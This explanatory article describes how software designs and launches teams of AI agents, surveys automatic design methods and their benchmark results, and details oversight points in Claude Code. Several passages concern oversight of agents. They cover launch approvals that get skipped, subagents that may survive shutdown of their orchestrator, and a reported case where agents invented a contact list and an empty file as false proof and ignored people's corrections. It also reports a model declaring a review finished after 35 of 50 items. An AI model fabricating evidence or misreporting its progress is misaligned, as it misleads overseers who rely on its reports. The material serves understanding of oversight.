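# Software that creates its own AI agents: how it works and how people can oversee it

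## What does it mean for software to create its own agents?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with instructions and tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal. A plain chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent built on the same model can look up a record, find that it is missing, search elsewhere and write the answer into a file. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) divides the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome, and does not count a system without such a loop as an agent. At first, people configured nearly all agents by hand. Software can now do much of that work. It writes instructions for other agents, picks their tools, starts them and merges their results, sometimes without anyone reading what it wrote.

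A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that combine their work through messages, shared files or a controlling program. The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the task, starts other agents and collects their results. A subagent is an agent that another agent started, either directly or by writing a program that started it. A meta-agent's task is to design other agents or whole multi-agent systems. The same software can be both orchestrator and meta-agent, but many orchestrators only start agents that a person designed. The design is the full specification of the resulting system: its agents, their instructions and tools, and the order in which they work.

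### What creating an agent involves

Software usually creates an agent by setting up an existing model for a task, without training a new one. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes any agent as a tuple of four entries, (I, C, T, M): an instruction, a working context (the material the agent can see), a set of tools and a model. Its orchestrator has only two actions, "Delegate" and "Finish". "Delegate" takes the four entries and starts a subagent, which runs on the chosen model without changing it, can use only the listed tools and sees only the instruction and the context. When the subagent is done, it returns a summary, any files it made and any error messages. "Finish" ends the run with an answer.

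That tuple has no separate entry for permissions. They come with the tools, so an agent with a payment tool can make payments. In a real company, a person or a program must also decide which records each tool can access, how much money it can move, and how long the agent can use it. These permissions and limits are the agent's grant, which matters at least as much for oversight as the wording of the instruction. A badly instructed agent that can only read will produce a bad summary, but one with a payment tool can lose money.

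Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to settle 1,200 refund claims with a total budget of $60,000. The orchestrator writes a program that starts 40 claim readers, each with 30 claims, and 4 payment agents, which pay the claims the readers approve. The company's staff wrote the request and set the budget, but no person wrote the instructions for the 44 subagents. Nobody at the company knows what those instructions are unless someone reads the program.

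*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for designing agent workflows, distinguishes three things that people tend to lump together as "the system": the reusable template, the structure that a particular run uses, and the trace, which is the stored record of what happened. In the refund case, the template may be little more than the orchestrator's own instructions and the list of tools it can hand out. The structure of this run is the program with its 44 subagents, and someone who reviewed only the template beforehand would have learned almost nothing about them.

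### Three degrees of automation

At the lowest degree, software starts copies of an agent that a person defined. The refund company's staff would write and test one claim reader, and the orchestrator would decide only how many copies to run and which claims each one gets. Several products of 2025 worked roughly like this. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Claude Research, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, in which engineers wrote the roles of particular subagents by hand and fixed how many the lead agent should start. The team of agents was attractive because it beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, though it used 3.75 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes and a customer pays for).

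The refund case as first told belongs to the middle degree, where software writes new agents and a new workflow (the order of steps and the flow of information) for each task. AOrchestra and *MANTA* (2026) both work this way. MANTA's planner first analyses the task's type, attributes such as ambiguity, and likely failures such as duplicated writes or weak verification. It then returns a compact plan for a small team. Ordinary code expands the plan and checks its format, but a bad plan can still pass this check.

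At the highest degree, software searches or trains for better designs over many trials. The refund company might give a meta-agent last year's claims, and the meta-agent would propose a design, run it on those claims, score it and try again. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes the general form. A search space defines the possible designs, a search algorithm explores them, and an evaluation function scores each candidate. In the paper's own method, Meta Agent Search, a meta-agent programs new agents in code and draws on an archive of earlier ones. *OptiMAS* (2026) lists related approaches. EvoAgent generates a population of specialist agents from one template by mutation, crossover and selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own program, including the code it uses to edit itself, and tests each version in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

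Searching for an agent design differs from writing a team on the spot because the result of the search lasts. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as self-evolving only if its experience persistently changes how it behaves, which rules out merely following a new instruction. The team that settles the refunds can be deleted once the last claim is paid, but a design that wins a search is reused repeatedly, along with any flaw the evaluation function failed to catch.

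Real systems mix the degrees. A company can train an orchestrator over thousands of trials and then let it write a new team for every task. Yue and colleagues class this as dynamic because the structure still takes shape when the task arrives. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that a designer fixes most of an automated research system before the run, but that a "meta-control policy" can reconfigure it during the run.

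The idea of automating design is older than language models. Hu and colleagues trace it to computer vision, where image features learned by neural networks replaced those designed by hand. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, then took over choices that engineers still made; neural architecture search, for instance, tries many network layouts and keeps those that score best. Language-model agents also began with hand-made parts, such as prompts that make a model reason step by step (2022) and the fixed job roles of MetaGPT (2023), a team of agents arranged like a software firm. AutoAgents, also from 2023, built a different team for each task, and a year later Hu and colleagues gave the automatic design of whole agent systems its name. But in 2025 *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, by Fang, Peng and colleagues, found that most systems still relied on manual configuration,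 while Epoch AI expected hand-written roles to give way to models trained to choose how many subagents to start, and of what type. By mid-2026, few of the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted deliberately connected agents, with coding tools the main exception.

### Where a person could step in

A person could review such a system at three points. They could check the design by reading the instructions, tools and workflow before anything runs, approve the launch of a specific team for a specific task, or review individual actions, such as a payment or a file deletion. Claude Code, a coding product whose model can write a script that starts many subagents, has a place for each kind of review. Anthropic documents an option to read the script, a launch prompt in some modes, and permission checks on the subagents' tool calls.

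When software copies an existing agent, people tend to skip the launch review. Staff examined the claim reader when they wrote it, and nobody wants to be asked again for each of 40 copies. Skipping this review is fairly easy to accept because the design review still applies to every copy.

When software writes a new team for each task, people usually skip the design review, because repeating it every time would slow down a method valued largely for its speed. Someone may still approve the launch, but one click now covers 44 agents, and the person who clicks has probably not read the program. Hu and colleagues argue that designs written in code are often readable, which makes them easier to debug and helps safety. These benefits depend on someone reading the code.

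While a search runs, there is no design review or launch review, because the meta-agent writes and starts one candidate after another. People still influence the search indirectly, through the search space and the evaluation function. If the search ends in one fixed template, the company can then take its time studying it. Yue and colleagues list ease of inspection and checking before deployment among the practical advantages of such templates. So although search is the most automated way to make a design, its result can be easier to review than a team written on the spot. This advantage disappears if the search produces a generator that keeps writing new teams.

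A person could in principle review every action at any degree of agent creation, but this becomes less practical as the number of actions grows. At one minute per claim, checking 1,200 refunds takes a person 20 hours, and the company turned to an orchestrator to avoid that work.

A review point also has to provide meaningful control. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop does not provide such control if that person receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the change that mattered. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and treats human approval as another fallible step in the agent's path, so the useful questions are when to ask for approval and what information to base it on.

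### Prediction, control and accountability

Software that creates agents resembles a manager who hires 40 temporary clerks without writing every instruction they receive, a situation companies have long coped with. Reid and colleagues accept much of this comparison, and say that narrow permissions, separation of duties and audit records carry over from human organisations. But they also point out that agents work faster than people can intervene, may exist only briefly and are not deterred by dismissal, and that many may run from one specification. Suppose the readers' instruction says to reject any claim without an original receipt, although the company also accepts card statements. One of 40 clerks would probably query the rule, but 40 copies of one reader are likely to apply it 1,200 times.

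Overseeing software that creates agents therefore involves three problems. The first is prediction, which means knowing what the system is likely to do before it acts. When a person configures a single agent, a company can test it and rely on the results until the configuration changes. A generated team may not exist until the task arrives, and tomorrow's team may differ, so what governance has to cover changes from run to run, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* observes. Testing each member separately is not enough, because agents affect one another. Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share chat and files. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. A second, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a plausible name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched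 for the list for four days, although people kept telling them that it did not exist. This was a small group that people had set up. They would have less chance to notice such a pattern forming in a team that software assembled for a single afternoon.

Control is the power to set limits that hold, and to change or stop the system in time. Limiting an agent limits the whole system when it is the only agent, but two agents in a team can each stay within their permissions and together break a rule. Suppose $500 of the refund budget remains. Two payment agents check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough money, and each pays a $400 claim. Neither exceeded its own limit, but the company is now $300 over budget. The $60,000 ceiling applies to the team as a whole, so something outside the individual agents has to enforce it. Similarly, shutting down the orchestrator does not necessarily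 shut down the subagents.

Accountability concerns who must explain the outcome, answer for it and put it right. *When Agents Act Unwatched* separates it from control, because stopping an action does not by itself make an organisation answer for it. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), every accountability framework from Roman tort law to the European Union's AI Act assumes that behind any consequential outcome there is at least one identifiable agent who was involved enough, and knew enough, to bear responsibility. The refund case does strain that assumption, although "every" is a large claim. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the AI Act also assumes that a system's boundary can be drawn when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the people involved have clearly separate roles.

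With one configured agent, those premises mostly hold. The company can find the person who wrote the faulty line about receipts and ask why. In the generated team, the manager set the budget, a supplier sold the orchestrator and a developer trained the model. All three contributed to the wrongly refused claims, but it's possible that none of them ever saw the sentence that caused the refusals.

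## How are agents and teams of agents designed automatically?

Hu and colleagues define an automatic search as having a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The search space limits what the software can produce. PromptBreeder, an early method, rewrites only the text of an agent's prompts, so it cannot turn a lone claim reader into a reader and a checker. Other methods rearrange the connections in a team, which they treat as a graph whose nodes are model calls and whose edges carry text between them. Hu and colleagues search ordinary Python code instead. Python can express any computation, so in principle this space contains every possible combination of prompts, tools and workflows, along with many programs that crash or do nothing useful.

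The search algorithm has to divide its effort between small changes to high-scoring designs and untried ideas, because a search that only makes small changes can get stuck on a mediocre design. The evaluation function is commonly the share of correct answers on a validation set, which is a set of tasks with known answers kept separate from the final test. Hu and colleagues mention cost, speed and safety as possible parts of the score, but their own experiments optimised performance alone. If the refund company scored designs only by how many of last year's claims they decided correctly, a step that holds large payments for human approval would not raise the score, so the search could drop it.

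### Searching for one lasting design

Meta Agent Search gives the meta-agent a framework of under 100 lines of code, which handles basics such as calling a model. To define a new agent, the meta-agent only has to write one function that takes in a task and returns an answer. The search runs as follows:

1. Researchers can start the archive with designs made by people, such as chain-of-thought (the model reasons step by step before answering) and Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its own answer).
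2. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent in words and writes it as code.
3. It reviews its own proposal twice to check that the idea is new.
4. The new agent attempts the validation tasks. If its code fails, the meta-agent repairs it and tries again, up to five times.
5. The agent goes into the archive with its score, and the next round starts from the larger archive.

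Hu and colleagues ran the search for 30 rounds on each of four question-answering benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the designer and the cheaper GPT-3.5 inside the agents. On MGSM, a multilingual test of school mathematics, the best agent found by the search scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent, in which copies of the model debate. The gain in reading comprehension was similar (79.4 against 65.8 on a 100-point scale), but the gain in graduate-level science was only three points, about the size of the margin of error. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they showed that a model could write agents that beat the standard designs of the time.

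A separate 25-round run on visual puzzles shows how the archive was meant to help. In round 3, the meta-agent wrote an agent that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best. It added a new kind of feedback in each of rounds 5, 11 and 12. None of these additions produced a high score right away, but the best agent of the run combined all three.

It is less clear that the archive helps in general. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) varied which earlier designs the meta-agent was given before it wrote the next one. When it was given all of them, as in Meta Agent Search, the resulting agents scored 41.2% on held-out MGSM questions, compared with 51.8% when it was given only the seven starting designs and 53.5% when it was given the seven best so far. Averaged over four benchmarks, the scores were 52.2, 55.9 and 55.2 respectively, against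 49.0 for the best starting design. The search therefore did find better agents, but the meta-agent did worse with every earlier design than with only the starting ones. Giving it the seven best looked strongest on the training questions but had no overall advantage on the held-out ones. Each figure averages only three runs, so the small differences mean little.

El and colleagues also found that the designs tended to get the same questions right. If the designs all fail on the same claims, there is little to gain from keeping several and sending each claim to the one that handles it best.

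*AFlow* (2024) stores the workflows it has tried in a tree. The root is a simple template workflow, and each branch is a modified version of the workflow it grew from. The algorithm is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, best known from game-playing programs, which tries out branches and increasingly focuses on the promising ones. In each round, AFlow randomly draws one workflow, with unequal odds, from the top scorers and the original template. The template stays in the draw so that the search can always start again from the beginning. A language model then looks at which earlier changes to the chosen workflow helped or hurt, and edits a prompt or the connections between steps. AFlow runs the edited workflow on tasks with known answers and stores the result in the tree.

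After a set number of rounds, the process outputs a Python script. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that a run limited to 20 rounds cost about $44. The script from that run drafts a solution, refines it and then checks for essential tools.

### Writing a new system for every query

A search of this kind produces one design for a whole class of tasks. That works well when refund claims are similar, but a $15 claim with a receipt does not need the same team of agents as a disputed $4,000 one. Query-level methods instead generate a new system for each request.

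Two methods from 2025, MAS-GPT and FlowReasoner, train a model to design teams of agents. MAS-GPT learns from examples of good designs, while FlowReasoner uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different designs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Both leave the models that carry out the design unchanged. According to *OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), FlowReasoner picks its agents from a fixed set, so it can rearrange existing specialists but can't create new ones.

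*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, called the orchestrator, to write a whole team of agents in a single step. The orchestrator calls two functions, create_agent and create_flow, and a fixed program turns those calls into a running team. It has access only to each subagent's name and settings. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The user chooses how elaborate a team the orchestrator may build, and the low setting allows at most one subagent. On competition mathematics at that setting, the orchestrator learned within 20 training steps to hand the whole problem to one subagent every time. On web research questions at the high setting, it typically ran three or four searches in parallel and added an agent to combine the results.

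The trained orchestrator scored 66.25% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 62.08% for the best of its ready-made subagents used alone. GPT-5 scored 55.00% in the same role without the training. In related tests, Ke and colleagues noticed that orchestrators built on reasoning models tend to solve the task themselves and then still delegate it to one simple subagent. Skill at solving problems seems to be partly separate from skill at dividing them up.

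OOPMAS needs no training and writes the agents as well as the workflow. Its meta-agent reads a batch of queries and writes a shared pool of agents, each as a Python class (a block of code that bundles instructions, tools and memory). For each query, it adds specialists if the pool lacks some expertise, then writes a main program that calls the agents. A simple check rejects programs that are malformed or never call an agent, and the rest run and get a score. When a program fails, the meta-agent diagnoses the fault, writes a correction and records the lesson in a library it can consult in later rounds.

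Cheng and colleagues report that OOPMAS, using GPT-5, scored 89.6% on 120 mixed questions in coding, mathematics and reading, against 71.5% for Meta Agent Search (usually called ADAS in this literature). AFlow's final workflow scored 90.0% on the coding questions and 0% on the others. These numbers probably overstate how well OOPMAS performs. The system appears to repair its programs on the same questions that count towards its score, which amounts to trying again after being told that an answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues also report the better of two configurations and include no single agent for comparison. Most queries ended after one agent call, so GPT-5 alone might have answered many of them.

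The approach also depends on a strong model. With the small GPT-5-nano, OOPMAS scored 51.0%, compared with 65.4% for AFlow, because a weak model writes unreliable agent code, while AFlow can reuse a workflow that already runs.

### Training the designer and the agents together

The methods described so far leave the models that carry out a design unchanged. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) calls this a "frozen-executor ceiling", because the agents' abilities limit how much a better plan can help. MetaAgent-X trains planning and execution together, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters from the open Qwen3 family.

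It has two policies. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action; here it is a language model. The designer policy receives a question q and writes a design d, a short Python script that assembles ready-made team structures, agent templates and tools. The executor policy plays all the agents in that script and produces a run e. The reward R(q, d, e) depends on the outcome, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. In the main experiments, a single model fills both roles, with different prompts.

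When a run fails, the design may have been bad, or the agents may have carried out a good design badly. To tell these apart, MetaAgent-X has a designer write several designs for each question and an executor run each design several times. The main experiments use four designs per question and run each four times, for a total of 16 runs per question.

The designer's credit depends on averages. Let R̄ᵢ be the average reward of design i over its N runs. Its advantage, which says how strongly training should favour that design, is

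Aᵢ = (R̄ᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ is the mean of the M averages, σ is their standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes designs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far a single update can move the model.

If two designs each run four times, and the first succeeds three times and the second once, their averages are 0.75 and 0.25. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25 (dividing by the number of designs). The first design's advantage is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.25 = +1, and the second's is −1. With only two designs, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the designs tie, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. With four designs, the advantages keep some of that information. For example, averages of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give advantages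 of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If every design does equally well, all the advantages are zero and the designer learns nothing from that question.

To score the executor, MetaAgent-X compares all the runs for a question, whichever design they followed. In the example, four of the eight runs succeeded, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If every run involves the same amount of agent activity, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. The one failure under the better design counts against the executor, although the designer still gets full credit for that design.

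The method gives every agent in a team the same reward for a run, so a checker that caught an error gets the same credit as the solver that made it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-Aware Policy Optimization*, instead reward each step in building the team. Their method builds a graph from ten ready-made agents and compares the quality of the answer before and after each expansion of the graph. The reward for an expansion is the difference in quality, plus a share of later improvements, minus a penalty for the computation used. When they replaced this with one reward for the whole team, average performance fell by 3.13 points. However, scoring half-finished answers requires a reference solution, which a company often lacks for its own work.

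MetaAgent-X trains its designer and executor in alternating stages of 30 steps, starting with the executor. When both learned at once, results improved quickly and then collapsed, until the model was repeating meaningless text up to its length limit. That version ended at 36.7% on mathematics and 25.2% on code. Training only the designer gave 38.6% and 27.5%, training only the executor gave 39.6% and 30.7%, and alternating gave 44.8% and 32.0%. Most of the visible improvement came during the executor stages.

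The evidence for repeating each design is weaker. Four designs with four runs each scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, while eight designs with one run each scored 33.3%. That is a difference of only two problems out of 30, and the extra runs may explain it, since the first arrangement used 16 runs per question and the second used eight.

The trained designer mostly designs very small teams. For the 2024 AIME, it chose a solver with a critic 70.0% of the time and a lone agent 18.9% of the time. On APPS, a set of coding problems, it chose a lone agent 55.2% of the time.

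### Does automatic design beat simpler methods?

The comparison in *MetaAgent-X* gives a mixed picture. With Qwen3 8B, the average scores on six mathematics and coding benchmarks were:

| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 27.16 |
| Single agent after reinforcement learning | 29.10 |
| ADAS (Meta Agent Search) | 20.35 |
| AFlow | 24.10 |
| MaAS, which trains a controller to pick steps for each query | 32.22 |
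| MetaAgent-X after learning from examples only | 32.17 |
| MetaAgent-X after full training | 38.33 |

ADAS and AFlow did worse than no team. But the experimenters reused AFlow's published workflows and the published ADAS mathematics agent instead of running most of the searches again for Qwen3, so the low scores mostly show that a design found with one model can fail with another. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that their designs transferred well between models.

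The fairest comparison for MetaAgent-X in the table is with the trained single agent, which it beats by about nine points. Part of that lead may come from training MetaAgent-X received before reinforcement learning, on about 11,000 examples produced by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. This training alone brought it to 32.17%, and the single-agent baselines seem not to have received it.

The table also omits a very simple baseline called self-consistency, which asks one model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. A team makes many model calls, and a single model also improves when given many calls, so beating one answer from one agent is little evidence that teamwork helps. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes crediting a team with a gain only when it beats a baseline that used at least as much computing, and ruling the gain out when a baseline that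 used no more computing than the team did equally well.

The difference in cost can be large. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the combined length of prompt and answer. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = ½), that is 10 + 10 = 20 answers. A vote among five answers is therefore a modest opponent for a debate among five agents. Even so, in an audit of nine studies of multi-agent systems in general, 123 comparisons showed a team beating a single answer, and in 53 of them the advantage disappeared against repeated sampling. On average, the teams were 4.2 points behind baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

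There is a theoretical reason to expect this. If every agent sees the same material, their messages cannot contain information about the answer that the material lacks. Discussion is then just one way of using computing time, and voting may be a better one. This argument applies to five agents arguing over one claim, but not to agents with different information, such as the 40 claim readers, each of which has its own 30 claims.

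*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six automatic design methods, including ADAS, AFlow and MAS-Orchestra, with a vote among five answers from one agent. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the tasks covered science questions, hard mathematics, software repair and web research. Voting usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Teams built on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did noticeably better than voting only on the mathematics section of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Four of the researchers had also worked on MAS-Orchestra, so the criticism comes partly from people who develop these methods.

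To check whether the earlier tasks were unsuited to teams, Jwalapuram and colleagues built one that should suit them. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices and a set of investors' trades, and asks which investor could have reached a profit target first or last. The work for each investor can be done separately. GPT-5 with voting solved 57.0% of the problems, and the best automatic method scored 6.0 points higher at nearly twice the cost. A team that the researchers designed by hand solved 96.5% for about the same cost as voting. One agent turns the problem into a fixed format, others look up prices and calculate, and ordinary code assigns the work and picks the final answer. The team's designers also wrote the task, and some of the gain surely comes from the code, so 96.5% is better understood as a ceiling than as a fair comparison. Still, the result shows that a much better design existed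 and that the automatic methods didn't find it.

Many of the generated systems were effectively voting. Of 14 final AFlow workflows, seven ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven did worse than the five-answer vote. In DyLAN, which picks its members from a pool of expert roles, the GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in over 90% of cases. Replacing the expert roles with identical assistants raised accuracy in one test from 53.4% to 54.4%.

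Other evidence favors using several agents. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) finds that, with comparable computing, debate beats self-consistency by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents, in which models build on one another's answers in layers, beats it by 2.7. These gains are small, and neither structure was designed automatically. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) finds that a single agent does better when both systems get the same number of tokens for reasoning, unless the single agent makes sufficiently poor use of its context.

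It is also unclear whether stronger models make teams more or less useful. Jwalapuram and colleagues saw large gains on expert mathematics only with their strongest models. Ke and colleagues found in controlled tests that teams helped a weak model on most kinds of task, but that the benefit mostly vanished with a stronger one. They suggest that teams help most when a model can almost do the task alone, which would fit both findings, since expert mathematics was still hard for GPT-5. The one lasting benefit they found was that teams held up much better when the researchers planted false intermediate results in the tasks, which cut the single agent's accuracy almost to zero.

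Later comparisons use newer models but mostly leave out the vote. Xu and colleagues tested their trained method on six benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini. It averaged 78.19, against 71.63 for a single agent reasoning step by step. ADAS (68.50) and AFlow (70.98) again scored below the single agent. The new method also beat four other automatic or team-based methods when the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra ran the designs. But it was compared with only two single-agent methods, one that answered directly and one that reasoned first, and each gave only one answer.

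*Skill-MAS* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026) also lacks a comparison with a single agent, although Lin and Qin co-wrote *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. Its method keeps the model fixed and improves a written guide to building teams. The meta-agent attempts each practice task five times, compares its better and worse attempts on the hardest tasks with the most variable results, and revises the guide. With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the finished guide gave an average score of 29.49 on four demanding benchmarks, against 21.29 for AFlow, the best of the five rival methods. Running it cost $2.82 on average, against $0.44 for AFlow. These results show that some automatic methods are better than others, but not whether any of them was worth using instead of a single agent.

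A search also has to recover its cost. El and colleagues measure this by the cost per correct answer, including the one-off cost of the search. Suppose a hand-designed agent costs the refund company 10 cents a claim and decides 80% of claims correctly, which is 12.5 cents per correct decision. A $60 search finds a design that also costs 10 cents a claim but gets 88% right. The search breaks even after 6,000 claims, five times as many as the company has. If the new design costs 11 cents a claim, the search never breaks even, because each correct decision again costs 12.5 cents, even without counting the $60. El and colleagues found that the best search paid for itself after about 15,000 questions on two of four benchmarks, and never did on the other two.

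This calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes. If each wrong refund decision costs the company $50, the better design in the example (at 10 cents a claim) saves $4 a claim and recovers the cost of the search after 15 claims. Automatic design therefore makes most sense where errors are expensive and the company can test designs against reliable answers. The case for using it as a general replacement for a single agent is currently weak.

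### What is left for a person to read

| Method | What a person can read | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Python code for each agent, with its score | Fixed once the search ends |
| AFlow | One Python script | Fixed once the search ends |
| MAS-Orchestra | A list of agents and connections | With every query |
| OOPMAS | Agent classes and a main program | With every query |
| Method of Xu and colleagues | A graph of ready-made agents | With every query |
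| MetaAgent-X | A short Python script | With every query |
| Skill-MAS | A written guide, and the team built from it | The guide is fixed; the team changes with every query |

Code is the most complete record of a design. Hu and colleagues ran all generated code in isolated environments and inspected it by hand, which is feasible for 25 or 30 designs, but other systems produce many more. OOPMAS can write 600 programs over five rounds for its 120 mixed questions, not counting repairs. A single 30-step training stage in MetaAgent-X, with eight questions per step, produces 960 designs and 3,840 runs. El and colleagues warn that systems produced by an automated design loop will be hard to audit or control before deployment.

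A graph is quicker to understand than a program, but it shows only which agents pass text to which. To know what a node labelled "critic" will do, a reviewer also needs to see its instructions and tools. The guide in Skill-MAS is written in ordinary language and is short enough to read and edit. But it gives general advice on dividing tasks, setting up agents and connecting them, so the team designed for a particular task may still surprise someone who has studied the guide closely.

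MAS-Orchestra, MetaAgent-X and the method of Xu and colleagues also produce trained weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine which design the designer produces next. Nobody can tell directly from those numbers whether it tends to include critics or leave them out. To learn how such a designer would handle an unfamiliar kind of claim, a company has to give it claims of that kind and look at the teams it creates.

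## How do products in use create agents, and what does a person approve?

The programmer Willison (2026) observed that subagents were a common feature of coding tools by March 2026. These tools generally rely on a general-purpose model, without the trials and scores that the research methods use. What a person sees and approves depends on the product and often on its settings. Claude Code is a useful example to follow in detail because Anthropic documents the steps between its model writing a program and the first subagent starting.

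### A team written as a program

For a small job, Claude (the model in Claude Code) starts a few subagents and reads their results before deciding what to do next. For a larger one, it can write a JavaScript program that starts the subagents and passes their results along. Anthropic calls this program a dynamic workflow. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, separate software called a runtime runs the program in the background and keeps the intermediate results in the program's variables. Claude gets only the final answer.

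Moving the plan into code is meant to make up for the weaknesses of a model that does a long job in one conversation. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), the model may stop after 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declare the job done. A loop in a program continues through all 50. The model also tends to favour its own findings when it checks them, and it can lose track of restrictions in the original request as the conversation gets longer.

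In the refund case, a simplified program might look like this:

```javascript
const claims = await agent('Divide the open refund claims into batches of 30.',
  { schema: batchList })

const decisions = await pipeline(claims.batches, batch =>
  agent(`Approve or reject each claim in ${batch}.
         Reject any claim without an original receipt.`))

return decisions.filter(Boolean)
```

The first call to `agent` starts one subagent, which returns a list of batches in a fixed format. `pipeline` then starts a claim reader for each batch. The last line discards empty results and returns the rest.

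Anyone who reads these lines can find the faulty rule about receipts, but two other problems are easier to miss. The number of readers isn't written in the program, because it depends on what the first subagent returns. If that subagent makes batches of 3 claims instead of 30, the program will start 400 readers. And when a subagent hits an error it can't recover from, its result is empty, so the last line drops it. If one of the 40 readers failed, the company would get a list that looks complete but is missing 30 claims. Anthropic's sample program ends with the same filter.

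Claude Code saves each run's program to a file. The user can read the program, compare it with an earlier one, or edit and rerun it. The program can't open files or run commands itself, so any harm must come through the subagents and their tools.

### What the launch prompt covers

Claude Code may ask the user to approve a workflow before running it. In the terminal version, the prompt lists the planned phases, which for the refunds might be "read claims" and "collect decisions". The user can run the workflow, cancel it or open the program. The desktop version shows the workflow's name, its phases and a caution about token use. A user who reads only the phase list would approve the workflow without seeing the rule about receipts.

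Whether the prompt appears at all depends on the permission mode, a setting that determines which actions need the user's consent.

| Permission mode | When the launch prompt appears |
|---|---|
| Manual, or accept edits (which approves file edits automatically) | Before every run, unless the user has waived it for a named workflow in that project |
| Auto | Before the first run only, and never with the "ultracode" setting on |
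| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Runs that another program starts | Never, though permission rules still apply to the launch |

In the manual and accept-edits modes, a user can waive future prompts only for a named workflow, which is one that came with Claude Code or a plugin or that someone saved. Claude Code doesn't offer the waiver for a program that Claude has just written for the current task. Anthropic gives no reason, but a fairly obvious one is that a saved workflow runs the same program next time, whereas a waiver for new programs would cover code that nobody has written yet.

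In auto mode, users approve only the first workflow launch. Claude Code records that "Yes" in their settings and starts later workflows without a prompt, whatever their programs contain. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends auto mode "for the best experience" with workflows, which steers users towards reviewing one launch and no others. For runs that another program starts, a single permission rule can also approve every workflow in advance.

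### What the subagents may do

After a user approves a launch, Claude Code still applies the same permission checks to the subagents' tool calls as to Claude's own. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally takes on the permission mode of the user's main conversation with Claude. If that conversation is in auto, accept-edits or bypass mode, Claude Code ignores any other mode in the subagent's definition, even a stricter one. Limiting a subagent's tools is a better way to restrict it, because that limit applies in every mode.

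The tool list matters because a subagent by default inherits most of the main conversation's tools, including those of connected outside services. If the refund company has connected a payment service, every claim reader has the payment tool unless someone excludes it. Permission checks may still block a payment, but a claim reader doesn't need the tool.

An ordinary subagent has no tool for asking the user questions, so a claim reader that is unsure about card statements has to decide for itself or note the uncertainty in its report.

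When a background subagent in Claude Code needs permission for an action, the request appears in the user's main session with the subagent's name. If the user's answer lasts beyond that action, it applies to the whole session, so a user who means to give one subagent a lasting permission also gives it to the main conversation. For long runs, Anthropic suggests approving the tools the agents will need before the run starts. This avoids interruptions, but the user then decides before anyone has seen what the agents will try to do.

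In auto mode, a classifier (an automatic background check) reviews the subagents' actions in place of the user. It doesn't treat instructions from the program as requests from the user. If Claude's program instructed a subagent to delete files, the classifier would not assume that the user wanted them deleted. This is a sensible safeguard, because otherwise Claude could in effect authorise its subagents' actions by writing the instructions into a program.

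### Limits, warnings and the ultracode setting

Some of the numbers in Claude Code's documentation are limits that the software enforces, and others are only advice. These are the defaults:

| Setting | Default | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once in a workflow | 16, or fewer on a small computer | Enforced; users can set it from 1 to 256 |
| Agents in one workflow run | 1,000 | Enforced |
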